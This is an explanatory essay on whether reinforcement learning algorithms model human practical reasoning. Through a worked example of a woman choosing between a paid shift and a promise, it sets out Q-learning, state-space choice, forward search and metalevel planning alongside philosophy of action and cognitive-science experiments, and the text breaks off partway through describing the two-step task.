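# Whether reinforcement learning agents model human practical reasoning

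## Practical reasoning and the reinforcement learning agent

Practical reasoning is reasoning about what to do, such as whether to take a job or how to get home. It ends in an action or an intention to act. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to behave from a reward, a number it receives after each action. The two subjects developed largely separately, but both use the word "agent", philosophers for a person who acts for reasons and engineers for a program that learns from reward. Since the 1990s, psychologists and neuroscientists have used reinforcement learning algorithms to explain how people learn and choose, and several philosophers now propose that human beings are themselves reinforcement learning agents. Others think the algorithms leave out whatever distinguishes acting for a reason from well-trained behaviour.

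Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, defends engineers' use of the word "agent" by comparing reinforcement learning with supervised learning, in which a system receives an input together with the correct output and adjusts itself to match. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned in this way to sort pictures into 1000 categories, and its answers had no effect on which picture came next. DQN, a program that reached human-level play on Atari video games in 2015, had no correct answers to copy. It received the pixels on the screen and the game score, and had to find out which joystick moves led to points, perhaps many steps later. Butlin calls such behaviour instrumental, meaning that the system produces an output because that output contributes to good performance over a whole stretch of interaction. He thinks this is enough for a minimal kind of agency in a system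 that also learns to respond selectively to its surroundings. He adds that most philosophical work on agency concerns creatures that make plans, collaborate and reflect on their own motives, but these abilities do not seem to him essential to being an agent. His argument leaves open whether they are essential to reasoning like an agent.

The announcement of UMass Amherst's *The First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium*, held in May 2026, lists the relationship between algorithmic learning rules and human cognition among the matters that "remain underexamined".

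### Ana's Saturday

Ana has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday. On Thursday her manager offers her a paid shift on Saturday. She cannot do both, and the manager wants an answer by that evening.

Ana believes that the shift pays well and that her friend has found nobody else. She wants the money, and she also wants the move to go smoothly. In 1963, the American philosopher Donald Davidson proposed that an intentional action is a bodily movement that a belief and a desire (or some other "pro-attitude") together cause in the right way. On this view, if Ana says yes to her manager, she does so because she wants money and believes that the shift will bring it. Philosophers disagree about what a desire is, and some theories tie it closely to reward.

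Ana deliberates. She thinks through her options and the reasons for and against each, rather than just registering two pulls and going with the stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* describes the standpoint of such deliberation as first-personal and normative. Her sister might predict what Ana will do from the evidence of past Saturdays. But Ana is asking what she should do, and even a very confident forecast of her own conduct would not answer that question.

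Philosophers disagree about where such reasoning ends. Joseph Raz holds that it ends in a belief, in this case Ana's belief that she ought to help her friend. John Broome thinks it continues until she forms an intention. Jonathan Dancy holds a view that many trace to Aristotle, that it ends in the action itself, which here is helping to carry the sofa. Ana may also conclude that she ought to keep her promise but take the shift anyway, a failure that philosophers call akrasia, or weakness of will.

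Suppose Ana decides to help with the move. She now has an intention, which differs from a belief in its relation to the facts. If she believes that the move is on Saturday and learns that it is on Sunday, she should give up the belief. But her intention to help is not mistaken just because she has not helped yet; she fulfils it by acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares intentions to an architect's blueprints, as opposed to sketches of a finished building. An intention is also more than a strong desire, because it is a commitment that constrains later deliberation. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes this as the central idea of Michael Bratman's planning theory. Having decided to help, Ana does not reconsider the whole question each time she gets a message.

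A normative reason is a consideration that favours an action, whether or not it motivates anyone. Ana's promise is a normative reason to help, and the pay is a normative reason to take the shift. Neither settles the matter alone, because one may outweigh or otherwise defeat the other. A motivating reason is the consideration in light of which a person in fact acts. If Ana turns the shift down because she promised, her promise is both a normative reason and her motivating reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) sets out an influential reading on which "normative" and "motivating" mark two questions one can ask about a reason, so a single consideration can answer both.

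A person can also have either kind of reason without the other. Derek Parfit imagines jumping into a canal because of a belief that seems to give him a reason to jump, when in fact he has none. If the canal is frozen and he has not noticed, he also has a reason not to jump, but it cannot motivate him because he does not know about it. Similarly, suppose Ana's friend postpones the move by a month and the message does not reach Ana. She arrives on Saturday morning ready to carry boxes. Her motivating reason is that her friend needs help today, but this is false, so it does not favour her going. The postponement was a good reason to take the shift, but it had no influence on her.

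The fact that Ana believed her friend needed help explains her arrival, but as she put on her coat she was thinking about her friend, not about her own belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona over an infidelity that never happened. His belief explains the killing, but the supposed infidelity is what motivates him. Many philosophers therefore treat explanatory reasons as a separate class from motivating reasons, and only a minority now agree with Davidson that motivating reasons are mental states.

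Finally, a person can have two reasons for an action and act for only one of them. Ana has promised to help a friend who owns a van, which she would like to borrow in the spring. She may help only because she promised, even though she is aware of the van, or only because she wants to borrow it. Her behavior would look the same to an observer in either case.

### The same choice as a decision problem

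Reinforcement learning starts from the Markov decision process, a formal model that the mathematician Richard Bellman set out in 1957. At each step, the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. The environment then returns a reward r and a new state s′. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s.

For Ana, one state might be "Thursday, promise outstanding, offer open", with two available actions, accepting and declining. Accepting leads almost certainly to a state in which she is on the Saturday rota and her friend is short of a helper. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The description of the state must therefore include any history that affects the outcome, which might include whether Ana has let this friend down before.

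The reward at each step is a single number, which may be positive, negative or zero. The agent's objective is the expected total over time, in which later rewards count for less:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it arrives at once, as 9 if it arrives one step later and as 8.1 one step after that. With a discount factor of 0, the agent considers only the next reward. In machine learning, a designer chooses the rewards to specify what the program should achieve. It is much less obvious what Ana's rewards would be, since nobody scores her Saturday.

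A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of each action. An action value, written Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, uses coffee to illustrate the difference between reward and value. Drinking coffee may be rewarding in itself. Grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but it has a high value because it is a step towards drinking the coffee. Similarly, Ana receives no money on Thursday for accepting a shift, and any value that accepting it has comes from the pay she will get on payday.

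The agent in this formal sense also includes only part of Ana. Its environment is everything it cannot change at will, which, as Haas notes, often includes parts of the agent's own body. The process that computes the reward also belongs to the environment. Ana the person, with her sore back and her liking for money, is therefore partly agent and partly environment.

### Learning what an action is worth

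An agent does not usually know its action values at the outset and has to estimate them from experience. One of the best-known methods is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. After each step the agent corrects its old estimate as follows:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The "max" term is the estimated value of the best action available in the new state. The whole bracket is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the new estimate and the old one. The learning rate, α (alpha), sets how much of that gap the agent closes with each update.

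Suppose Ana has had offers like this one before, she chooses by Q-learning, and her stored value for accepting is 4. She accepts. The immediate reward is 0 because the pay comes later. The best action in the next state has a value of 10, the discount factor is 0.9, and the learning rate is 0.5.

Error: 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5

New value: 4 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5

If the same thing happens again with the other numbers unchanged, the value rises to 7.75, then to 8.375, and so on towards 9, where the error disappears. If the stored value of declining is 7, an agent that always took the highest-valued action would never have accepted, and so would never have found out that 4 was too low. Most policies therefore leave some chance of taking an action that looks worse. With this exploration, Ana's estimate passes 7 the second time she accepts, and she prefers accepting from then on.

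The value of 10 in the example comes from earlier corrections. Butlin describes how credit for a reward passes back through the actions that led to it. The last action before the reward gains value first, and on a later pass the action before that one gains value too. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the learning rate shrinks in a suitable way, the estimates converge on the values of the best possible policy.

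This calculation does not include the promise. The promise can make a difference in only two ways. It may be part of the state, so that Ana stores separate values for offers that clash with a promise and offers that do not. Or it may affect the rewards, for instance through an unpleasant conversation with her friend on Sunday. Someone who thinks people are reinforcement learners has to say that one or both of these is enough to account for the promise's role in Ana's reasoning.

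The temporal-difference error also links reinforcement learning to neuroscience. In the mid-1990s researchers found that the firing of dopamine neurons in monkeys closely followed an error of this form, and later studies found the same in many other species. The psychologist Anne Collins (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, reviews the later evidence and still finds it strong, though she reports that dopamine signals are more varied than the early work suggested and carry information about more than reward. She also notes that some reinforcement learning algorithms improve the policy directly and estimate no values. So evidence that people learn from reward is not yet evidence for valuationism, the view that learned representations of value, consulted at each decision, control human action.

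### With and without a model of the world

Q-learning is a form of model-free learning. The agent stores a value for each action but does not represent what the action leads to. In model-based learning, the agent learns the outcomes and rewards of its actions, then works out the actions' values by searching forward through the possible outcomes.

Model-based learners and Q-learners can respond differently when circumstances change. Suppose Ana's stored value for accepting a shift is 6.5, and her employer announces a cut in Saturday pay that reduces the true best next value from 10 to 2. A model-based learner puts the new figure into its model and gets 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 before it acts again. A Q-learner whose states take no account of the announcement keeps the value at 6.5. If it accepts another shift, the value of accepting rises to 7.75, because the stored value of the next state is still 10.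 That stored value falls only when the reduced pay arrives, and the value of accepting starts to fall only the next time the learner accepts a shift. Most people in Ana's position would reconsider on the day of the announcement.

Conditioning by reward and punishment therefore describes only the model-free half of reinforcement learning. Psychologists often pair model-free learning with human habits and model-based learning with flexible, goal-directed action. This pairing is convenient, but Collins cites growing evidence that it does not divide the underlying mental processes correctly.

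### What "model" means in the question

The "model" in "model-based" reinforcement learning is the agent's own knowledge of its surroundings. The word has a different meaning in the question of whether reinforcement learning models human practical reasoning, where it refers to a scientist's or philosopher's account of a person. Such an account can succeed in three different respects.

A reinforcement learning model may predict human behaviour. A researcher could give Ana a long series of choices between paid work and free time, find the learning rate and discount factor that best fit some of her answers, and use them to predict the others. Success would show that Ana chooses as if she were maximising discounted reward. Economists have long been content with claims of this type. In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, Haas contrasts neoclassical economists, who treat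 value mainly as a theoretical construct that accounts for people's choices, with neuroeconomists, who hold that the brain actually assigns values to the options.

The neuroeconomists' claim is about the process behind people's choices, and a good forecast of those choices does not establish it, partly because the algorithms are so flexible. In a laboratory task, people may hold a rule in mind, such as which pile of laundry goes in which bin. Collins warns that researchers can mistake this use of working memory for reinforcement learning because the algorithm fits the resulting choices. She concludes that what cognitive scientists call reinforcement learning in people is best seen as a mixture of processes, some of which are not reinforcement learning in the engineer's or the neuroscientist's sense. A poor forecast is also hard to interpret, because the researcher had to decide beforehand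 what the states, actions and rewards were, and a different decision would have yielded very different predictions from the same algorithm.

A correct description of the process would still not show that the process is reasoning. Suppose two people decline the shift. One declines because she takes her promise to count against accepting. The other declines only because a string of quarrels has pushed the stored value of accepting below that of declining. Reinforcement learning describes the second person completely. It is disputed whether the first is a more elaborate case of the same thing, with a richer state and a better model, or whether treating something as a reason is a different kind of achievement.

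A similar gap appears when people attribute intentions to programs. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, notes that programs trained by reinforcement learning have no explicitly modelled beliefs or reasoning processes, so an observer can only infer their intentions, and only with some probability. The thesis treats an intention as a state of the world towards which the agent plans. One of its measures, agency, is the probability that the agent reaches a given outcome when it does its best to bring the outcome about, minus the probability when it does its best to avoid it. If the move would have a 0.9 chance of being finished on Saturday with Ana's best efforts, and a 0.4 chance despite her best efforts to obstruct it, the figure is 0.5. This measure helps to show what an agent's behaviour is directed at, but an agent could steer reliably towards an outcome without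 having the kind of commitment Bratman describes, which keeps a question settled.

The philosophers who think that people are reinforcement learners mostly mean it as a claim about process. Haas assumes that reinforcement learning is "to some degree meaningfully instantiated" in living minds. She argues that minds also rank things as better or worse, in addition to representing how they are, and that this ranking is one of their basic functions. She is willing to relax the assumption about the brain and treat the framework as a very useful way of thinking about decisions, which is a much weaker position. In his Amherst symposium talk, *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Chandra Sripada says it is plausible that human beings have a reinforcement learning architecture, but that this is an open empirical question. He names Haas, Timothy Schroeder, Peter Railton and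 Peter Carruthers as philosophers who have defended the idea in detail.

The doubts come from older traditions in the philosophy of action and mainly concern whether the process counts as reasoning. Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) identifies intentional actions as those to which a certain question "Why?" applies, and holds that a person who acts intentionally knows what she is doing. For Bratman, the missing element would be the settled commitment that comes with an intention. Christine Korsgaard sets a stricter condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*, she holds that behaviour counts as a full-fledged action only if it is attributable to the person as a whole, not merely to some part of the person's psychology.

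## How a situation becomes a decision problem

Textbook reinforcement learning algorithms start with a list of states that someone else has drawn up, but Ana has no such list. On Thursday afternoon she knows that her manager wants an answer, her back is sore, she has promised to help a friend and rain is forecast for the weekend, along with thousands of other things. Before she can compare her options, she has to settle which of these facts her decision depends on.

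The list of states, called the state space, sets out the distinctions between situations that an agent uses when it decides. Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021) warn in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards* that "environment" in reinforcement learning means this formal space, not the physical world around the agent. The agent cannot respond to a fact that makes no difference to the state.

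Suppose Ana's manager often offers her Saturday shifts, and one offer in four clashes with a promise. Accepting is worth 9 when she is free and 3 when she has promised, because of the quarrel that follows. Declining is worth 7 either way. If her states separate the two kinds of Thursday, she learns to accept when she is free and to decline when she has promised. If her only state is "shift offered", she learns a single value for accepting, which settles around the average:

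0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 3 = 7.5

This average is more than 7, so she accepts every time, whether or not she has made a promise. If half the offers clashed, the average would be 6 and she would decline every time, even when she was free on Saturday. More experience would not help her, because her estimate is already correct for the state she is using.

An engineer would call this a badly chosen state space and add the promise. Ana has no engineer.

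### Simplifying a maze

Nobody can consider every fact, so people also have to leave things out. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that people form a simplified version of a task, which they call a construal, and plan within that. The best construal balances the quality of the plan against the burden of keeping details in mind:

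VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

VOR stands for value of representation. π_c is the best plan for the simplified task c, and U(π_c) is how well that plan works in the real task. C(c) is a penalty of one point for each cause-and-effect relation that c includes, such as being blocked by a particular wall.

Suppose a maze has seven obstacles, the shortest route takes 12 steps, and a person loses one point for each step taken and each obstacle considered. Someone who considers all seven obstacles finds the shortest route, for a value of −12 − 7 = −19. If only two obstacles affect the route, the best construal includes just those two, which gives the same route for a value of −12 − 2 = −14. Someone who considers only one of the two bumps into the other and wastes four moves, for a value of −16 − 1 = −17.

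In the experiments, participants moved a dot through mazes of this kind, crossing an 11-by-11 grid to reach a goal. Each grid had a central cross and seven blue obstacles, whose arrangement changed from maze to maze. In the first experiment, Ho and colleagues analysed data from 161 people who each worked through 12 mazes and, after each one, rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. On a scale from 0 to 1, reported awareness of an obstacle rose by about 0.13 for each standard-deviation increase in the model's prediction.

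People might remember an obstacle just because they had looked at it or steered around it, so the researchers tested two groups that did not have to plan. One group saw the same patterns for the same length of time while waiting for a red dot to appear. The other followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along a path that an earlier participant had taken. The model still helped to predict what the planners remembered after the researchers controlled for what these two groups remembered. In another version, participants had to uncover the obstacles one at a time with the mouse before they moved, and the model predicted which ones they would uncover. The planning experiments included 825 people. On every measure, the model was one of the two most important of eleven predictors, which included distance from the route and the traces that ordinary search would leave.

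This is good evidence that people's simplifications depend on their goals, but it does not show how people arrive at them. Ho and colleagues derived the predictions by computing a plan for every possible subset of obstacles, which means 128 subsets for a maze with seven obstacles. They stress that this procedure is not meant to describe what people do. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) explain in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* that it would be odd for people to do this, because scoring a simplification exactly means considering the full problem, which is more work than never simplifying.

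As an alternative to the value-guided model, Chen and colleagues propose that a person starts with almost nothing in mind, imagines moving along a route, and adds an obstacle only when the imagined route is about to hit it. They tested this on Ho's data. In the two experiments with hidden obstacles, their model's predictions correlated with people's behaviour at 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the value-guided model. In a recall experiment, the two models performed almost equally well.

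They then designed a task to distinguish the just-in-time model from the value-guided model. Participants predicted where a ball would land after it fell through a set of obstacles. The ball was likely to hit some obstacles that made no difference to where it landed. It would hit others only about half the time, but these had a large effect. Participants remembered the obstacles that made no difference better. The just-in-time model's correlation with their recall was 0.84, while the value-guided model's was −0.65. So people may often end up with roughly the representation that a cost-benefit calculation would produce, without doing the calculation.

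The layout of a maze also affects which obstacles people are aware of. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* reanalyses Ho's maze data and adds a laboratory experiment with eye tracking. People who were aware of one obstacle tended to be aware of its nearest neighbours too, whether or not these affected the route. The value-guided model does not predict this.

In all these tasks, the researchers told participants what the goal was. A construal in Ho's model also keeps the original state space, actions and utilities, and simplifies only what causes what. *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) comes closer to studying the choice of a state space, although it still gave participants ready-made settings to choose from. Its 70 participants worked on causal learning tasks and chose at each step how finely to observe. They moved away from the coarsest setting, which took the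 fewest resources, towards the medium one, which was enough for the task.

### Masha's lunch

Everyday decisions seldom come with the options already specified. A person planning tomorrow can ask "should I work or relax?" or "should I stay home or go somewhere?", and may end up with a very different day depending on the question. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, uses such cases to argue that the choice of a state space determines which problem a person is solving. Two friends playing the same game of tic-tac-toe may be solving different problems if one keeps track of the running score and the other, a beginner, watches her opponent's face for a wince. Having the right concepts is not enough to make an option part of the problem, since someone who knows what jai alai is may still never ask herself whether to play it.

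Her main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha disavows the rule that separates meat from dairy, and her feelings have changed to match. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself, "meat or dairy?" If she asked "spicy or not?", she might eat something else. Does Masha still value any part of her old way of life?

According to what Aronowitz calls the simple reward theory, to value something is to experience reward in situations linked to its existence or well-being. Masha gets no reward from keeping meat and dairy apart, so on this theory she does not value doing so, and her categories are only an outdated way of describing food. Aronowitz uses the theory as a stand-in for any view that places a person's values entirely in reward or in the action values learned from it.

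Aronowitz accepts that a view like this is right for some agents. A designer might build a robot to escape from hedge mazes and fix its rewards first, with a large reward for getting out and a small penalty for time. Given the mazes and the resources that computation takes, the designer can use Ho's formula to work out the best state space, which might be a simple floor plan. A robot that trims the hedges would instead need a state space that includes their height and length, and one that clears the paths would need the weight of the objects lying on them. An observer who saw only the three state spaces could guess which robot had which job, but would learn nothing about the robots' goals that was not already in the rewards. Aronowitz calls this relation "mere reflection", and in such a case she sees no reason to count the state space as part of the robot's values.

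She argues that human state spaces do not come from current rewards in this way. Much of her evidence concerns how people divide experience into events. People who want very different things still largely agree on where one event ends and the next begins, for example when somebody walks out of a house. Language also has an influence. In a 2018 experiment by Johannes Gerwien and Christiane von Stutterheim, French speakers watching videos were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when someone changed direction, which matches how the two languages use verbs of motion. Personal history probably matters too, because stored memories are slow to update. Masha's upbringing therefore helps predict her question about lunch, while her present rewards do not.

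Aronowitz adds that it would take people a lot of work to keep their categories in line with their values, since they would have to re-sort what they had learned every time their values changed. Her argument is about agents with limited time and memory. An ideal reasoner would not have this difficulty, because in the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, an act is equally desirable however one divides up the possibilities.

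Aronowitz concludes that a person's state space is itself part of what the person values. Masha is ambivalent, and could resolve this by changing either her categories or her explicit values. In another of Aronowitz's cases, Hamza always chooses the option he thinks is best for birds, but he sorts windows into single- and double-pane and never considers their coating, which affects birds much more. On the simple theory, his values are fine and he should fix his categories. On Aronowitz's theory, he cares about birds in one way and not in another. Zaid, in a further case, does not care about birds, but he has picked up his bird-loving brother's way of dividing up the world by planning things with him. Aronowitz thinks this gives Zaid some reason to start caring, though she is not sure the verdict is intuitive.

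Aronowitz's evidence supports the claim about causes better than the conclusion about values. A French speaker who marks a new event when someone turns a corner need not value corners. People in the maze experiments noticed some obstacles only because these were next to important ones, which is not a way of valuing them. Aronowitz also says she knows of no experiment on whether past values persist in present state spaces.

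Another, simpler explanation is that Masha keeps asking her old question because replacing it takes effort. *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* reports two online studies, with 377 and 294 adults, that tested a model in which people avoid both complicated representations and switching between representations. The model explained participants' good choices, bad choices and reaction times. Aronowitz could accept this, since she thinks state spaces are useful for storing values partly because they change slowly. But if effort could also explain why Masha's categories persist, their persistence alone cannot show that they are values. It would help to know whether Masha is reluctant to give them up once she notices them.

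Her more modest claim, that what people do depends on categories their current rewards do not determine, is hard to deny. Someone with a complete list of Ana's rewards still could not tell whether she will think of her promise on Thursday.

### Seeing what matters

Some moral philosophers hold that noticing the promise is already part of practical reasoning, perhaps the most important part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates Aristotelian theories with the "ultrarefined sensibilities" of the practically intelligent reasoner. In *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, an essay on Aristotle, Wiggins (1980) calls this ability situational appreciation. A situation does not come with a list of all the human concerns it involves, and a person of practical wisdom is good at recognizing and applying the relevant ones.

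The aim may also be vague. Ana wants to be a good friend and has to work out what that would involve this Saturday. Wiggins distinguishes this from finding a means to a settled end, such as a cloak for keeping warm. Carrying her friend's boxes would be part of being a good friend, not just a means to it.

John McDowell's "Virtue and Reason" (1979) argues that rules cannot replace this kind of perception. Most people have many concerns that could bear on a situation, and McDowell doubts that anyone could write down principles that determine which should prevail in every case. When a kind person acts well, part of the explanation is that she sees one fact rather than another as salient, meaning that it stands out as the one to act on. Two people might care equally about money, rest and their friends, but only one might be struck by the fact that this friend has found nobody else.

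Barbara Herman reaches a related view from Kant's ethics in "The Practice of Moral Judgment" (1985). Kant's test is, roughly, whether a person could will that everyone act on the same principle. But the test is of little use unless the person has already described the action in morally relevant terms. If someone breaks a promise to earn some money, the action fails the test under that description but passes easily as "I will take a paid shift." Herman proposes that people acquire "rules of moral salience" as they grow up, which pick out the features of a situation that need moral attention. In an example from an earlier paper of hers, a sympathetic passer-by feels moved to help a man struggling late at night with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum, though the man may well be a thief.

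One might object that noticing is not reasoning, since it simply occurs to Ana that her promise matters, without any inference. People blame a driver for missing a stop sign, but they don't think that seeing one takes reasoning. A follower of McDowell could answer that anyone with working eyes can see a stop sign, whereas Ana sees her promise as counting against the shift only because she understands what promises are. If the objection is right, noticing comes before practical reasoning and is not part of it, but it still determines what Ana will reason about.

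### What learned representations track

Someone who thinks people are reinforcement learners could point out that DQN, a neural network that learned to play Atari games, learned for itself which differences between screens mattered. They could then argue that Ana's sensitivity to promises may come from the same sort of learning on a larger scale.

The strength of this reply depends on which differences training makes a network track. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) compares two networks trained on a maze with six two-way choices on the way to the goal. The networks were identical except for their output layers. One was trained with DQN, which learns action values, and the other with PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. Once both could solve the maze, the researchers compared the internal activity each position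 produced.

In the DQN network, activity was similar for positions with interchangeable rewards and routes to the goal, even if the best move was different. In the PPO network, activity was similar for positions that shared a best move, even if they had little else in common. The groupings were very different, since only 5% of the pairs that shared a best move were also interchangeable. A third network, which learned values but gathered experience the way PPO does, grouped positions as DQN did. Halvagal and colleagues conclude that the difference comes mainly from what each method trains the network to do.

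A learner like PPO would tend to group the Thursday when Ana has made a promise with a Thursday when she has flu, because the best action in both cases is to decline the shift, even though she owes somebody something only in the first case.

A learner that estimates values might distinguish those two and still fail to represent the promise. On one standard definition that Halvagal and colleagues discuss, two states are equivalent if every action brings the same reward in both and is equally likely to lead to equivalent states. Suppose Ana has an excuse that her friend will believe, and she would not feel bad about using it. Then whatever she does, her later rewards will be the same as if she had never promised. By this definition, a Thursday with the promise is equivalent to a Thursday without it, and a learner that treats them as the same state gets no less reward. On Wiggins's or McDowell's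 view, someone who saw no difference between them could have missed the most important fact about the situation. According to Rusanen and colleagues, however, a representation in reinforcement learning succeeds by helping to maximise reward, not by being accurate.

A defender of the reply can make promise-breaking affect the reward, for instance through a pang of guilt. The two Thursdays then differ in value, so training will tend to make the agent represent them differently. This is a plausible account of how children first come to notice promises, and it fits Herman's idea that people acquire moral salience through their upbringing. But to produce the pang at the right moment, something must already recognise that Ana is breaking a promise. The learning algorithm does not explain this recognition, because the reward comes from outside it. The standard of success also stays the same. If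 Ana's guilt faded as she grew older, and breaking promises did not lower her reward in any other way, she would no longer need to represent promises, and by the algorithm's standard nothing would have gone wrong.

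## Deliberation as simulation of outcomes

Even with both the shift and the promise in mind, Ana still has to compare her options. An agent with a model of its surroundings can do this by forward search. It simulates each action and what might happen next, then adds up the rewards, weighting each outcome by its probability.

Say the shift is worth 10 to Ana if it goes ahead and nothing if her employer cancels it, which happens one Saturday in five. Helping with the move is worth 7, and she takes that to be certain. Saturday is one step away, so the discount factor of 0.9 applies once to each option:

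Accept: 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2

Help: 0.9 × 7 = 6.3

She is about to accept when a colleague tells her that business is slow and the shift now has a 50% chance of being cancelled. She searches again, gets 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5 for accepting, and immediately switches to helping. As with the cut in Saturday pay, a model-free agent with stored values of 6.5 for accepting and 6.3 for helping would keep accepting until it had experienced some cancelled shifts.

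Psychologists have seen both patterns in rats. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes a study in which rats learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter then paired the food with illness while the lever was out of reach. When the lever came back, moderately trained rats left it alone, but extensively trained rats kept pressing. People form similar habits. After nine trips through a virtual maze, most people missed half of the shortcuts that later opened up. But they seldom expect others to act out of habit. Gershman and colleagues showed 264 people a figure that took the same route home either two or eight times before a shortcut opened. Even after eight trips, 86% predicted it would take the shortcut.

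An immediate switch is good evidence that an agent has a model, but weaker evidence that it searched the model when it chose. Daw points out in *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search* that a neural network could settle on the values of all the actions together, without tracing paths one by one. There is also some evidence that people apply new information to related choices while they are learning it, or later at rest, so they have the answer before they need it.

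An agent can even contain a model that its designers never gave it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment. Their method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, many times over. A competent agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve, so its choices give away the probabilities. If p is the true probability of an event, n is the greatest number of sub-goals in a sequence and δ is the agent's failure rate compared with the best possible agent, the error in the recovered probability is at most

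√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a flawless agent and sequences of up to 101 sub-goals, an observer could estimate a probability of 0.8 to within about 0.06. The theorem does not cover agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. For other agents, it blurs the line between model-free and model-based learners, since a program trained without an explicit model may have one anyway. But having a model does not make the program a deliberator, because the odds of cancellation could be implicit in its policy without its ever simulating Saturday in advance.

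### When to stop thinking

Ana's search stopped at the cancellation. If she had gone on, she might have noticed that a cancelled shift would leave her free to turn up late at the move, which is worth 5. The general formula for forward search includes later choices of this kind:

Q(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The Σ means the agent adds up the bracketed term for every state s′ that might come next, weighting each by its probability. To find the "max" term, it applies the same formula again. With even odds of cancellation, the value of accepting becomes 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5) = 6.75. This is more than the 6.3 for helping, so looking one step further reverses Ana's decision.

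She could look further ahead, but the work grows very quickly. With four options at every step, there are over a million ten-step plans. Daw notes that model-based learning is easy, because the agent only has to record what each single step leads to, but that choosing is hard. For a model-free learner, learning is hard and choosing is easy.

One way to handle this is to treat thinking as a decision problem too. In a "metalevel" Markov decision process, the state is what the agent has worked out so far. The actions are single steps of thought, such as imagining one more outcome, and stopping to carry out the best plan found. Each step of thought incurs a small penalty, and stopping earns a reward equal to the expected value of the chosen plan. The agent should keep thinking only while the expected improvement in its plan exceeds the penalty for more thought.

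For example, before Ana has thought about what she would do if the shift fell through, her figure of 4.5 for accepting is an average guess. She might think further thought has a one in four chance of raising it to 6.75 and a three in four chance of lowering it to 3.75. If the figure rises, she changes her mind and accepts, gaining 6.75 − 6.3 = 0.45. If it falls, she helps with the move, as she would have done anyway. The further thought is therefore worth 0.25 × 0.45, or about 0.11. She should do it if the time and effort would lose her 0.05, but not if they would lose her 0.2. Further thought that could not change her decision would be worth nothing.

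Sripada lists this framework as reinforcement learning's account of deliberation and practical reasoning, and cites experiments that Callaway and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2022. In the first experiment, 95 people guided a cartoon spider through a web for three moves at a time. Each of 16 places in the web hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. Before moving, participants could click on places to reveal the points there, starting with those nearest the spider, but each click meant a three-second wait. The researchers used clicks to stand in for steps of thought because they could learn little about a person's thinking from the final choice alone. A similar web had only eight routes, but a person could explore it in more than 2.7 billion ways.

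Participants earned 4.94 points more per round than they would have by clicking at random, and only 0.92 fewer than the best possible result for the same number of clicks. They mostly explored whichever route looked best so far, which is close to the ideal strategy for this web. The ideal model best predicted the clicks of 45 participants, the simpler rule of always exploring the most promising route was best for 41, and other models were best for the remaining nine.

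In two further experiments, with 298 and 291 people, the researchers changed where the large gains and losses lay. People compared the first steps of several paths when the extremes came at the start, and followed one path to its end when the extremes came there. When people could click anywhere, they looked at the final places first if the big rewards were there. In a fourth experiment, 93 people planned a road trip and looked up hotel prices by typing in city names. In seven of the eight environments across the four experiments, the ideal model predicted people's exploration better than flexible combinations of known rules of thumb did.

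People also departed from the ideal. They preferred to explore in the order they would travel, even when this had no advantage. When deciding when to stop exploring, they gave too little weight to how much better the best route was than the next best.

This is strong evidence that people adjust their planning to the problem, at least when they can practise and see the results straight away, but it is less informative about how they do it. Finding the ideal way to explore the web means solving a problem with more than four billion states, which is far harder than moving the spider. Ana could not solve a problem like that before she started thinking about Saturday. A short cut that values each thought as if it were the last one before the decision predicted the clicks poorly. People may instead learn from experience which thoughts tend to be useful, but the researchers say that nobody yet understands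 how such learning could be so fast.

*Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* extends the idea outside the laboratory, to a game in which players plan in their heads. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* observes that most planning experiments have used problems small enough to search completely. Chess is too large for that, which makes it a useful test.

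### The two-step task

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) provides the best-known evidence that people combine planning with model-free learning. Seventeen people each played 201 rounds of a game for money. In every round they first chose between two symbols, here called A and B. A led to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue one 30%, and B did the reverse. On either screen they chose between two more symbols, each with its own chance of paying out, which drifted slowly during the game.

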